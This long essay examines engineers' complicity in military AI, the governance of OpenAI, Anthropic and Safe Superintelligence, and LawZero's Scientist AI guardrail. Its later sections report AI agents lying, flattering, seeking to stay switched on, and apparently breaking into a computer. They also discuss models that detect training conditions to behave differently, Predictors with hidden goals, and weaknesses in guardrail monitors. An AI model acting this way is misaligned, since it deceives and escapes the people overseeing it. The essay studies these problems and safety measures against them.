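Kutz's main example in *Complicitous Accountability* (2000) is the 1945 bombing of Dresden. Thousands of airmen took part, and the firestorm would have been much the same without any one of them. Kutz holds each airman accountable because each intentionally took part. Pauer-Studer (2018), in *Complicity and Conditions of Agency*, quotes his principle that I am accountable for what we do together "independently of the actual difference I make".

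Two of Kutz's examples resemble AI work. An engineer designs control modules for a large company and has reason to believe the company also puts them in landmines. Miriam, who has pacifist leanings, works in a university laboratory on technology that the Defense Department pays for and will probably use in weapons. She says she only works in the lab. Kutz replies that what she does there makes sense only as part of the larger project.

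The legal philosopher John Gardner finds this sort of view puzzling, because it is unclear how a person can be tainted by wrongdoing outside their control. Part of the answer is that someone can cause a harm without making a difference to whether it happens. An airman whose bombs burned down a house caused that fire, even if the next crew would have burned it down anyway. Likewise, an engineer whose code guides a weapon helped to cause the resulting deaths, even if they would have happened without her because someone else would have done her work.

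Pauer-Studer has a different objection to Kutz, whose account relies on what people can believe about themselves. Some people easily convince themselves that they only work in the lab, so she would ask instead whether Miriam's description of her job fits the rules and aims of the institution she serves. Lawson (2013), in *Individual complicity in collective wrongdoing*, goes further than Kutz and blames anyone who knowingly takes part, even if they make no causal contribution. Read broadly, this could include the canteen staff, so the view is plausible only if it allows for degrees of blame.

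An engineer who trains a general-purpose model helps sell a tool with many uses, which is less serious than joining the team that adapts it for targeting. But after the news reports about Claude and the attack on Iran, she can't say she had no idea her model might be used in war. She may still be justified in taking part if doing so prevents enough harm.

### An illustrative calculation: join, refuse or join and improve safety

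Suppose a company offers an engineer a job building a targeting system that she has concluded the world would be better without. The figures here are imaginary. The system will kill ten people a month by mistake, about 500 in all, until the army retires it on a fixed date. Her work would bring it into use two months earlier than if the post stayed empty, killing 20 more people. If she refuses, there is a 90 per cent chance that the company hires someone equally good.

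| Her choice | Months gained for the project | Deaths from earlier use | Deaths prevented by her safety check | Net deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses | 90% × 2 = 1.8 | 18 | 0 | 18 |
| Joins and does the job | 2 | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| Joins and adds a safety check that nobody else would add | 2 | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| Adds the check, but works so fast that the project gains three months | 3 | 30 | 10 | 20 |

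If she joins and simply does the job, her decision leads to two extra deaths rather than 20. Replaceability excuses most of the harm here, and would excuse all of it if an equal replacement were certain. With the safety check in place, eight fewer people die if she joins than if she refuses. Joining remains the better choice if the chance that her managers keep the check is above 20 per cent, though someone who wants the job will be tempted to overestimate that chance.

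The excuse fails if she is unusually good, because nobody as good would replace her. In the last row, joining does more harm than refusing, even with the check. In 2025 Meta reportedly offered a few AI researchers more than $100 million each. It would hardly have offered that much if the next applicant were just as useful. The excuse also fails if refusing would free her for work that saves more than eight lives.

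Sometimes refusal works only if many people refuse. Suppose the company needs ten such engineers, only 40 people are qualified, and it will give up if it can't fill every post. The first 30 refusals save no one, and the 31st saves 500 lives. If the engineer sees a 2 per cent chance that exactly 30 of the other 39 will refuse, her own refusal would save ten lives on average, which is more than the eight she would save by joining and adding the check. If the chance is 0.1 per cent, her refusal would save half a life on average.

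Engineers can make refusal more likely to work by pledging to refuse only if enough others do, so that nobody gives up a salary for a refusal too small to matter. In 2018, enough Google employees protested to get the company to drop Project Maven. The Pentagon then hired other contractors, which suggests that a boycott has to include everyone who could do the work if it is to stop such a project.

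### "Better us than them"

In 2015 Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that if AI was going to happen anyway, it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". They helped found OpenAI that year. Anthropic, whose founders had left OpenAI, calls its strategy "a calculated bet" and argues that if powerful AI is coming regardless, developers who care about safety should be at the frontier.

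A company that justifies itself this way has to be right about four things:

- others would build comparable AI about as soon without it;
- it is more careful than whoever would lead instead, and will stay so under commercial pressure;
- being in front lets it influence its competitors or the law;
- its own efforts don't speed up the others so much that the extra danger cancels out the benefit.

The first is plausible today, when several companies are only months apart, though each reached this point partly because it was chasing the others. The evidence on the second is mixed, since competition has led both Anthropic and OpenAI to loosen safety commitments. The third has some support, because competitors copied Anthropic's safety framework.

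The fourth is the most doubtful. Suppose, with imaginary figures again, that the chance of disaster is 20 per cent if a reckless developer leads and 10 per cent if a careful one does. If the careful developer enters the race and has an even chance of leading, the overall risk falls from 20 to 15 per cent. But if competition makes both cut corners, raising the figures to 30 and 15 per cent, the overall risk rises to 22.5 per cent. The careful developer's entry has then made disaster more likely, even though its lead would still be half as risky as its competitor's. Similarly, in the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, adding a team usually increases the danger.

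Another objection is that any developer can make this argument. Governments make it too, as President Trump's memorandum on military AI did about America's competitors. If five developers each believe they are the most careful, at least four are wrong, though all five may be sincere. Outside inspections are therefore better evidence of how careful a company is than the company's own opinion.

Williams described the general problem in 1973. Someone who always does the least bad thing needed to prevent a worse one will act pre-emptively, and an opponent who knows this will escalate. Each step looks justified, but the process as a whole is disastrous. Williams concluded that people need to be disposed to limit their reactions, even when this leads to a worse result in the particular case.

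Even so, a careful company could stay in the field and move more slowly. In Gan's model of three companies, this led the other two to slow down a little as well. If the careful company closed, its staff and investors might go to less careful competitors. A company that justifies its work as "better us than them" should also state in advance what would make it stop. The Manhattan Project's scientists had no such rule, and only Rotblat left on moral grounds once the fear of a German bomb had gone.

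### Norbert Wiener's letter

The mathematician Norbert Wiener spent part of the Second World War working out how to predict an aircraft's path so that guns could hit it. In December 1946 a researcher on guided missiles at Boeing asked him for a copy of a wartime report. Wiener refused, and The Atlantic Monthly published his letter the following month as "A Scientist Rebels". He wrote that he did not expect to publish any more work that could do damage "in the hands of irresponsible militarists". He admitted that Boeing could get the report elsewhere if it tried, so his refusal was only a protest. The report came out as a book in 1949.

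Wiener avoided military work until he died in 1964. Missile development went on without him, and his university, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, remained a major military contractor. He acknowledged the case against refusing in *Cybernetics* (1948), where he wrote that suppressing the new field would only leave it to "the most irresponsible and most venal of our engineers". He thought the best that scientists could do was explain the dangers to the public and work on subjects far from war, such as physiology.

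### Computer scientists against "Star Wars"

Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility began in 1981 as an email discussion at Xerox's research centre in California. It campaigned against DARPA's Strategic Computing Program and then against the Strategic Defense Initiative, or "Star Wars", President Reagan's plan for a shield against Soviet missiles. It mainly argued that nobody could make the software reliable enough, because nobody could test it under real conditions before a nuclear war.

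David Parnas, a leading software engineer, resigned from one of the programme's advisory panels in 1985 for the same reason, giving up $1,000 a day. He published a series of short essays explaining his decision. The Pentagon could appoint someone else to the panel, but that wouldn't undo his public criticism. Thousands of academic scientists also pledged not to take the programme's money, including more than half of the professors in the top twenty American physics departments.

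Other researchers joined the programme. The technical criticism had more effect, and in 1988 Congress's Office of Technology Assessment warned that the software might fail catastrophically the first time anyone needed it. The United States never built the shield Reagan described, though its cost and the end of the Cold War probably mattered more than the protests. Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility dissolved in 2013.

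### Civil clauses at German universities

A civil clause (*Zivilklausel*) commits a university to research for peaceful purposes only. The University of Bremen adopted one in 1986 and reaffirmed it in 2012, and about 70 German universities now have similar clauses. A clause solves part of the replaceability problem, because a professor who turns down a weapons project knows that colleagues at the same university can't accept it. The army can still go to a company or another institute and read what the university publishes.

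Enforcement is weak. In 2013 German journalists reported that at least 22 universities and research institutes, including Bremen, had taken Pentagon money since 2000. Universities could describe much of this work as basic research, which is hard to classify as civilian or military.

Civil clauses have lost political support since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. North Rhine-Westphalia had already removed its legal requirement for them in 2019. Bavaria banned them in 2024, and opponents have challenged the ban in the state's constitutional court. Bremen still has its clause, and state law there requires universities to have one.

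### The Science Council of Japan

The Science Council of Japan, which represents the country's scientists, declared in 1950 that it would never take part in research for war. It repeated the commitment in 1967, after news that the US Army had helped fund a physics conference in Japan. These statements were not legally binding, but for decades most Japanese universities avoided military research.

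In 2015 the defence ministry began offering research grants open to universities. The Council responded in 2017 with a statement that upheld the two earlier ones and warned that the grants would give the government too much influence over research. Many universities told their staff not to apply, and university applications fell from 58 in 2015 to about ten a year by 2019. This is the clearest case of a collective refusal changing what researchers did, although the ministry could still fund companies and government institutes.

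It didn't last. In 2022 the Council's president wrote to the government that it was no longer realistic to sort research simply into dual-use and other kinds. In 2025 universities, under financial pressure and offered more attractive terms by the ministry, submitted more than 100 applications.

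## What happened to AI labs founded as safer alternatives?

Someone who thinks the existing AI companies are reckless, and doubts that refusing to work for them will change much, can start a more careful one. OpenAI's founders did this because they distrusted Google. Former OpenAI staff later founded Anthropic and Safe Superintelligence because they had come to distrust OpenAI. To compare these labs fairly, we need to know what each lab's founders promised, who could enforce the promise, and what happened when keeping it became expensive.

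### OpenAI as a non-profit

OpenAI's founders promised when they announced it in December 2015 to develop AI for the benefit of humanity, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". They added in its incorporation document that it would not exist for anyone's private gain and would make its technology open source "when applicable". In a 2018 charter, OpenAI also promised that if another careful project with similar values came close to building AI that could outperform people at most valuable work, it would stop competing and help that project.

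As a non-profit, OpenAI had no shareholders, so its directors did not have to earn anyone a return. The attorneys general of Delaware, where it was registered, and California, where it operated, could intervene if it misused charitable assets.

But OpenAI received too little money. Backers had pledged $1 billion, and OpenAI later put its total donations at about $130 million. GPT-4 alone cost more than $100 million to train, according to the chief executive, Sam Altman. Elon Musk, a co-founder, wrote in 2018 that OpenAI needed billions of dollars a year, according to emails it published in 2024. He had also wanted to turn it into a for-profit company under his control, and he left the board in February 2018.

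In March 2019 OpenAI set up a commercial arm that could take investors' money but limited their returns. The first investors could receive at most 100 times what they put in, and the non-profit would get anything beyond that. The non-profit's board stayed in charge, and OpenAI advised investors to think of their money "in the spirit of a donation". Microsoft invested $1 billion that July and about $13 billion in all, much of it as credit for using its computers.

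### The board crisis of November 2023

On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board fired Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Microsoft offered to hire him and anyone who followed him. Fortune (2026) reports that nearly all of OpenAI's 770 employees threatened to leave. Many had a financial reason to want him back as well as loyalty to him, because investors were about to buy employees' shares at an $86 billion valuation. Altman returned within days, and most of the directors who had removed him left.

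Accounts differ on whether safety was the cause. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) cites an independent review that blamed a breakdown in trust rather than concerns about AI safety, while Fortune mentions reports that safety played a part. Both may be true, since a board can't do much to oversee safety if it can't rely on what it is told. Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, said in 2024 that Altman had given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes.

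OpenAI's board had the legal power to fire Altman, and no investor had a vote. But Microsoft had leverage without one, because it supplied the company's computers and could hire its staff. The board couldn't stand by its decision without risking the company's collapse.

### The restructuring of October 2025

Investors next demanded changes to OpenAI's legal structure. Those who put $6.6 billion into the company in October 2024 could ask for it back if OpenAI did not restructure within two years. In 2025 the Japanese firm SoftBank reserved the right to halve a planned investment of up to $40 billion if OpenAI did not restructure by the end of that year.

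OpenAI first proposed that its non-profit give up control and become a large charity with shares in the business. In May 2025, after objections from former employees and talks with the two attorneys general, OpenAI decided that the non-profit would keep control. That October, the commercial arm became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company that must weigh a stated public purpose as well as shareholders' returns. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, holds 26 per cent of it. The restructuring removed the limits on investors' returns. It also ended the Foundation's right to everything above those limits, which would have been worth a great deal of money if OpenAI became as valuable as its founders thought possible.

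The Foundation kept considerable powers on paper. An agreement with California's attorney general confirms that the Foundation can appoint and remove every director of the company. Its safety committee can halt a model's release even if the model meets the company's safety thresholds. On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' returns.

It is less clear that the Foundation would use these powers. Many of its directors also sit on the company's board, and Ellen Aprill, a specialist in non-profit law, told Stokel-Walker that it is hard for them "not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". Two Foundation directors have no vote on the company's board: Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, and Paul Christiano, who joined in September 2026. Altman or someone he designates normally decides whether a model is safe enough to release,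 so the committee would have to overrule that decision to stop a release.

### Musk's lawsuit

Musk, who by then ran a competitor, sued OpenAI and its leaders in 2024, accusing them of breaching a charitable trust and enriching themselves. According to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026), he had put $38 million into OpenAI in its first years. On 18 May 2026, after three weeks of testimony, an advisory jury took about two hours to find that he had sued too late, and the judge accepted its verdict.

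Schrager reported in the Daily Journal, a legal newspaper, that OpenAI had argued that Musk's direct donations stopped in 2017 and that its for-profit arm began in 2019. An expert witness for Musk had just started explaining how $134 billion of OpenAI's value came from those donations when the clerk announced a verdict.

The jury therefore never decided whether OpenAI had broken its founding promise. It also didn't decide whether Microsoft had aided any breach or whether Musk's attempts to hire OpenAI's staff undermined his case, according to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*. The time limit was three years, but OpenAI took more than six to go from its first commercial arm to a public benefit corporation, and donors are poorly placed to stop such a slow change. The attorneys general were more effective because OpenAI wanted their agreement before restructuring.

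### Anthropic's founding and its public benefit duty

Dario Amodei, his sister Daniela and several colleagues left OpenAI at the end of 2020 and founded Anthropic the following year. They made it a public benefit corporation and took investors' money from the start, so it would be unfair to accuse them of abandoning a non-profit ideal. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who had long worried about dangerous AI, led its first funding round, which raised $124 million.

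In *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023), Anthropic wrote that it did not want to speed up progress in AI capabilities, and that it had trained the first Claude in spring 2022 but used it for safety research instead of releasing it. It now sells some of the most capable models in the world. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) reads the prospectus for the company's share sale as a plan to have AI improve AI, with a warning that Anthropic will lose to its competitors if it fails. Mowshowitz also takes the prospectus to mean that Anthropic will not slow down unless the whole industry does.

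In its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), Anthropic accepts a duty to balance its shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people its conduct materially affects, and its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity". The duty mostly protects directors who want to put the mission first. For example, in ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), Berkeley law professor Stavros Gadinis said that Twitter's directors had to accept Musk's very high offer for the company even if they thought he would be bad for public debate. Directors of a public benefit corporation could have weighed that concern against the price.

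The duty does much less to restrain directors who favour profit. Delaware law lets them strike almost any balance that a reasonable person could approve, and members of the public can't sue. Shareholders in a private company can sue over the balance only if they hold at least 2 per cent of the shares, which for Anthropic would have meant about $19 billion of stock at its May 2026 valuation of $965 billion. In a listed company, $2 million of stock is enough. Going public has made the duty much easier to enforce, but only for people rich enough to own that much stock, and they may well prefer profit.

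### What the Long-Term Benefit Trust can do

Anthropic's more original safeguard is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, designed to have five trustees with no financial interest in the company. The trust holds a special share that lets it elect and remove four of the seven directors. The founders helped choose the first trustees, and the trustees now elect their own successors. In *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), the trust's designers called it "a kind of modest experiment". They also explained that a large enough majority of shareholders could override it, and that the required majority would grow over time.

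Critics worried about that override for years because the trust agreement was secret. When the pseudonymous analyst loops (2026) wrote *Anthropic's corporate structure* that October, they could still only guess how it worked. Anthropic published the agreement later that month because it was selling shares to the public.

According to loops, the trust's appointees also lacked a majority in practice, because one of the trust's four board seats had been empty since May. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders, and Dario Amodei, as chief executive, could usually break a tie. The trust must still receive advance notice of some major steps, such as handing a sufficiently capable model to someone else.

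Since the share sale, the seven co-founders have held 50.1 per cent of the votes on general shareholder matters, which lets them choose the other three directors. According to Mowshowitz, the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that the company counts as "controlled" under stock-exchange rules, so it doesn't need an independent committee to nominate directors, and that Daniela Amodei sits on its nominating committee. Kevin Frazier of the University of Texas told Stokel-Walker that he had seen nothing requiring the board to decide whether to release a dangerous model.

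These arrangements protect Anthropic's mission well against ordinary shareholders, but much less well if the founders change their minds. The trustees have not yet publicly opposed the founders on anything important.

### Anthropic's suppliers and its public offering

Anthropic completed its initial public offering on 20 November (Anthropic, 2026). The sale, at $83 a share, raised about $92 billion for the company before fees. *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share* (Oreskovic, 2026) put the company's value at $1.5 trillion.

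Most business partners that have invested in Anthropic hold non-voting shares, but they have other ways to influence the company, as shown by the contracts described in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026). Google can tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets, which are blacked out in the published versions. Broadcom, which leases chips to Anthropic, will accept up to $42 billion in notes instead of rent. The notes normally carry 9 per cent interest, which Anthropic adds to the debt every quarter. If Anthropic used the full amount, it would owe about $3.9 billion more after a year.

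*Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) reports $417 billion of future leases for computing and infrastructure. Mowshowitz counts roughly $800 billion of compute commitments, presumably because he includes other contracts. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was $16.8 billion, and at that rate $417 billion is more than six years of revenue.

By Mowshowitz's count, before the share sale Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion, so it could afford to delay a model by several months. But it couldn't stop growing for long and still pay for the computers it has ordered.

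### Safe Superintelligence

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and its chief scientist, was on the board that fired Altman, but he later signed the employees' letter asking for him back. In June 2024, a month after leaving OpenAI, he founded Safe Superintelligence with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy. They promised to build a single product, a safe AI far more capable than people, to sell nothing before it was ready, and to keep the work "insulated from short-term commercial pressures". In September, Gross said the company would spend a couple of years on research before bringing anything to market.

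The founders announced no non-profit parent, trust or public benefit duty, so outsiders have no known way to enforce the promise. Whether the company keeps it depends on the founders and on investors who agreed to wait. Those investors provided $1 billion in 2024 at a valuation of $5 billion, and another $2 billion in 2025 at a valuation of $32 billion, although the company had no revenue. The investors included Alphabet and Nvidia, which both make AI chips.

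In 2025 Meta tried to buy the company. Sutskever refused, but Gross left to join Meta, and Sutskever took over as chief executive. That November Sutskever argued in an interview that $3 billion went further than it seemed, because competitors spend much of their money on serving customers and developing products. He also said he might release something earlier than planned, partly because people need to see powerful AI to understand it.

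By the end of 2025 the company had released no product and published almost nothing about its research. It had kept its promise not to pursue customers, but outsiders could not tell whether its work was safer than anyone else's. OpenAI and Anthropic have broken more promises, and outsiders know this partly because both published much more about what they would do.

### How the need for compute changes a lab

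A lab that wants to study the most capable models has to train or obtain them, and the cost soon exceeds what donors will give. It turns to investors, who want a return, and to chip and cloud companies, which want a customer that keeps growing. It needs products to satisfy them, and serving millions of customers takes still more computers.

Investors without board seats can still influence decisions by attaching conditions to their money, as SoftBank did with OpenAI and Google did with Anthropic. Employees with valuable shares also have a personal reason to oppose anyone who puts the company's growth at risk, which helped defeat OpenAI's board. And even if investors make no demands, labs need revenue to pay for long-term chip contracts. Anthropic still has this need, although its founders have largely solved the problem of shareholders' votes.

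A lab can avoid repeated fundraising by selling itself to one rich owner. DeepMind's founders did this in 2014, when they sold their London laboratory to Google and secured a promise of an ethics board. They later spent years negotiating for more legal independence, but Google ended the talks in 2021 without granting it.

Safe Superintelligence has shown that a famous researcher can raise billions without selling anything, at least for a while. But its investors expect a return eventually, and few other people could raise money on those terms. LawZero, a non-profit, relies on donations and is developing a different kind of AI.

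### Did the missions erode or change the industry?

| | Dropped or loosened | Kept so far |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Freedom from the need for profit; limits on investors' returns; most open-source releases | The non-profit's power to choose the directors |
| Anthropic | Reluctance to advance the frontier; the 2023 pledge to pause training if safety measures fell behind | Public benefit status; the trust's right to elect most of the board; its two limits on military use |
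| Safe Superintelligence | Nothing announced, though Sutskever has said the plan may change | No products, as of the end of 2025 |

People who think the missions eroded can point to OpenAI's tax returns. In the return for 2023, the non-profit described its mission as building AI that "safely benefits humanity, unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". The return for 2024 dropped both "safely" and the clause about money. A change of wording proves little on its own, and OpenAI's agreement with California contains more specific safety duties than the old sentence did, but the clause about money had plainly stopped being true.

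On the other reading, these labs changed what the rest of the industry considers normal. Other developers adopted their own versions of Anthropic's 2023 safety framework, as *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* recounts. In 2025 California passed a law requiring the largest developers to publish such a framework, so Anthropic could weaken its own in 2026 but could not drop it. Leading companies now also routinely publish test results and safety research alongside their models.

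Some of these publications deserve little weight. Anthropic has promised the public a report every year, though Delaware requires a public benefit corporation to report to its shareholders only every two years. But in Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026), the company assesses itself against goals it chose, and the foreword mostly lists good things people have done with Claude. The risk reports that METR reviewed are more useful because they contain claims that outsiders can challenge.

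It is also hard to know how much of this would have happened anyway, since DeepMind was publishing safety research years before Anthropic existed. The new labs intensified the competition that safety policies are supposed to manage. OpenAI's founders had wanted to keep Google from dominating AI, but when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Google's managers declared a "code red" and rushed to release a competitor.

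Each reading is right about some of the labs' promises. The labs mostly gave up promises that limited their growth. They kept and spread practices that cost little compared with their revenue, such as testing models and publishing the results. The Foundation's control of OpenAI is the clearest case of a costly promise that survived because outsiders could enforce it. Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms was also costly, but no law or trustee required it, and the company's structure would have allowed its leaders to accept.

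## Can a non-profit lab build a different and safer kind of AI?

OpenAI and Anthropic changed how an AI company was owned and governed but built much the same kind of model as their competitors. LawZero, a non-profit in Montreal, wants to build a different kind. Its founder, Yoshua Bengio, shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest prize, for his work on deep learning. In 2023 he was the lead signatory of an open letter urging companies to pause work on their most powerful models for six months. The companies did not pause, and Bengio decided that warnings were not enough, as Patriquin (2026) recounts in *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI*. He launched LawZero in June 2025 to build a system he calls Scientist AI.

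### Goals that nobody chose

Bengio, in *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, traces incidents such as the Hugging Face break-in to the way companies train their models. Developers first train a model to imitate text written by people with their own goals. They then reward it for finishing tasks and for giving answers that human raters like. After training, the model keeps behaving as if the rewards were still coming. One result is flattery. A more dangerous one is that a capable system may learn to pursue staying switched on and gaining control without anyone asking it to, because both help with almost any goal.

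Bengio offers these as hypotheses. The link between ratings and flattery is well documented, but the reason a particular agent broke into a particular computer is much harder to establish. If he is right, a careful company that trains its models in the usual way will have the same problem as a careless one, even with a better board.

### Facts, claims and probabilities

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) proposed separating intelligence from agency. Their proposed system, Scientist AI, would understand the world very well but have no goals and few means of acting. Its core, the Predictor, would answer questions of the form "if *x* is true, how likely is *y*?"

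*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes how to train such a predictor. A program first rewrites the training data as statements that are either true or false. "Hello!" is neither, but "Yoshua said 'Hello!'" can be true. The program records most text as who said what, where and when. For example, it would record the claim that the Earth is constantly accelerating upwards as something that appeared on the Flat Earth Society's website in 2025, not as a fact. It records direct measurements, the results of computations and proven statements as facts.

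The Predictor then has to explain why people said what they said. Its possible explanations must always include that the claim is true, and might also include that the writer was mistaken or had something to sell. An ordinary language model learns what a person would probably write next, whereas the Predictor learns to estimate whether the claim is correct. A user could ask it whether a drug company would call a drug safe and whether the drug is safe, and get different answers.

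The Predictor handles uncertainty using Bayes' rule, the standard method of revising probabilities as evidence comes in. Every possible explanation starts with a probability that halves with each extra bit of length, so an explanation ten bits longer than another starts out 1,024 times less likely. Explanations that fit the dataset, *D*, then become more probable. The ideal answer is P(*y* | *x*, *D*), the probability of *y* given *x* and the data, averaged over all the explanations according to their revised probabilities. No computer can calculate this exactly for questions about the real world. Training moves the Predictor's own answer, Q(*y* | *x*), towards the ideal one, and more computing power should bring the two closer.

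For harder questions, a second component called the Explainer generates intermediate statements, like the steps in a proof sketch, and the Predictor estimates how likely each one is to be true. People can read these statements and check the reasoning.

The design also restricts what training may reward. A forecaster who gained from being right might predict a bank's failure and so start the panic that ruins it. LawZero therefore wants to train the Predictor on a fixed set of data and never reward it for what happens after somebody reads an answer. The Predictor may forecast the effects of its own answers, but developers may not choose one version over another because they like the effects of its answers. Bengio and his co-authors call this "consequence invariance". The Predictor also keeps no memory between questions, which makes it harder for the system to pursue a plan over many answers.

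### One decision by the guardrail

According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, Scientist AI will first be used as a guardrail for agents built on models such as Claude and Gemini. Before an agent acts, the Predictor estimates the probability of a specified harm with and without the action. Ordinary software then blocks the action if the difference between the two estimates reaches a threshold. Bengio and colleagues measure this difference in log-odds. The log-odds of an event with probability *p* are the natural logarithm of its odds, *p* / (1 − *p*).

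*AI Safety* (2026) uses the example of an agent that proposes to install a software patch. Suppose, with imaginary figures, that the agent works for a hospital, and the harm is that doctors lose access to patients' records for more than an hour this week. If the agent does nothing, the chance of that is 0.1 per cent. Two explanations fit the way the hospital's system has behaved so far. The first, with a weight of 90 per cent, is that the records program doesn't use the file that the patch changes, so the risk stays at 0.1 per cent. The second is that it does use the file, and then the risk is 20 per cent. The Predictor's estimate is

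0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 20% = 2.09%.

The log-odds rise by 3.06, from −6.91 to −3.85. If the hospital has set the threshold at 1, the guardrail blocks the patch. A system that picked the more likely explanation would let the patch through.

The agent then tries the patch on a copy of the system, and nothing breaks. The weight of the second explanation falls to 0.5 per cent and the estimated risk to 0.2 per cent, so the guardrail allows the patch.

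| Proposed action | Risk if blocked | Risk if allowed | Rise in log-odds | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untested patch | 0.1% | 2.09% | 3.06 | Block |
| Tested patch | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.69 | Allow |
| A patch for a system that is already failing | 10% | 20% | 0.81 | Allow |

The last row shows a weakness in the rule. The guardrail blocks an action that adds two percentage points of risk but allows one that adds ten, because the ten-point increase only slightly more than doubles the odds. A relative measure makes sense for catastrophes, which normally have a tiny probability. For everyday harms, a hospital might prefer a limit in percentage points.

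Small risks can also accumulate. Ten actions that each double the odds would all pass the guardrail, but together they would raise the risk from 0.1 per cent to about 51 per cent. Bengio and colleagues recognise this problem and suggest a budget for the whole series. With a total budget of 1, the guardrail would stop the second such action.

People still have to define the harm. Under the 2025 proposal, the system would consider several readings of each vague rule and block an action if it is too likely to break any plausible reading. "Do not disrupt patient care" might then cover a postponed operation as well as a crashed server.

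### How strong is the safety argument?

A guardrail is worse than useless if the Predictor has developed a hidden goal and understates the risks of actions that serve it. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues prove an upper limit on the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor:

chance of a dangerous Predictor ≤ *C* × *R*.

A huge number of untrained Predictors with random settings could, in principle, be grouped by similar scores on the training objective. *R* is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group, and *C* is the most by which training could multiply that share. If *R* were one in a billion and *C* were 1,000, the chance would be at most one in a million.

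The proof is only a few lines long, so the strength of the guarantee depends almost entirely on whether *R* and *C* are really small. The argument for a small *R* is that serious harm would require many coordinated errors. In Bengio and colleagues' example, a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot would have to misjudge 100 dangerous messages to each of 100 users. If each error had an independent chance of one in 100, the chance of all 10,000 errors would be 10 to the power of −20,000.

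They call that figure illustrative, and the theorem itself does not assume independence. But errors in neural networks often have a common cause. A Predictor that had not learned about one kind of manipulation might misjudge all 10,000 messages for the same reason. According to an appendix to the 2026 paper, dangerous Predictors could be much more common if training hardly penalises the errors that make them dangerous.

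*C* is plausibly small because training never rewards the consequences of an answer, and so does not favor dangerous Predictors. This is an advantage over training on people's approval. In practice, nobody can calculate *C* or *R*. Researchers could refute the claim about *R* by finding many dangerous Predictors with similar scores, but failing to find any would not prove it.

The Predictor might also contain knowledge that never appears in its written explanations. Alignment researchers call the problem of extracting it "eliciting latent knowledge", and Bengio and his co-authors say they have only partly solved it.

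### What LawZero has and hasn't tested

LawZero has published a theory of Scientist AI but no test of a complete system. The closest thing to an experiment on its *Research* page used ordinary open-weight language models from the Llama, Olmo and Qwen families, with 8 to 32 billion weights. The researchers disturbed a model's internal activity while it processed one sentence, by blanking out part of the activity or adding random noise. They then asked the model multiple-choice questions, such as which sentence it had been processing when they did this. All the models could answer that question easily, often with perfect accuracy, and could learn from examples to tell blanking from noise.

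This matters because some developers use the same kind of blanking, called dropout, during training. A model that detected it might be able to distinguish training from real use and behave better in training. The result is a reason to want a system that gains nothing from behaving differently in training, but it is not evidence that Scientist AI would be such a system.

The 2026 paper lists what the program that separates facts from claims must do, but it doesn't provide a finished program. Nobody has shown that a Predictor trained this way would be as capable as current models, or that its probabilities would be accurate enough to trust in a hospital. The full design also requires training a model from scratch, because an existing language model has already learned human goals from human text.

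In the short term, Bengio and colleagues planned to adapt existing language models into guardrails. LawZero intends to demonstrate its first working products in 2027. If those products use adapted models, they may be useful but will provide little evidence about whether the safer design works.

### Would customers want an AI that doesn't act?

Companies build agents because customers want finished work. A programmer would usually rather have a fixed program than an estimate of how likely a fix is to work.

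Bengio answers in the 2025 paper that some of the most valuable work doesn't need an agent. In science, for example, the system could work out which experiment would best distinguish between two theories, and people could carry it out. This is persuasive for drug research, where a laboratory has to run the experiment anyway, but it doesn't give companies a reason to stop selling agents that program overnight.

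The guardrail avoids this competition because it works alongside other companies' agents. LawZero is also researching its own agents based on the Predictor, but it acknowledges in *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) that the current safety argument doesn't cover them.

### Turning the predictor into an agent

Someone with access to the Predictor could ask it which action is most likely to achieve a goal, carry out that action, report the result and ask again. A short program could repeat this thousands of times. Bengio and colleagues describe this method and warn that people might use it "for military or economic purposes". The combined system would pursue the goals of whoever ran it, even though the Predictor would still have none of its own.

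An army could use a Predictor for targeting without the loop, since a targeting officer wants an honest estimate of which house an enemy commander is sleeping in. A model of the world good enough to prevent harm will often be good enough to cause it.

The proposed protections are guardrails on the Predictor's own answers, tight security and the law. The first two work only while LawZero controls the weights. At its launch, LawZero (2025) described AI as "a global public good", but it can't give everyone a copy of Scientist AI without also letting them remove its guardrails.

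### Wrong estimates and false alarms

The safety argument is about hidden goals, but an honest Predictor can still be wrong. If nobody has recorded a certain kind of accident, the data may contain no sign that it could happen.

Even an accurate guardrail can raise mostly false alarms when harmful actions are rare. Suppose agents propose a million actions a day, of which 100 are harmful. A guardrail that catches 99 per cent of harmful actions and wrongly blocks 1 per cent of harmless ones would stop 99 harmful actions and 9,999 harmless ones. About 99 in every 100 alarms would be false. Annoyed customers would press for a higher blocking threshold, which would let more harmful actions through.

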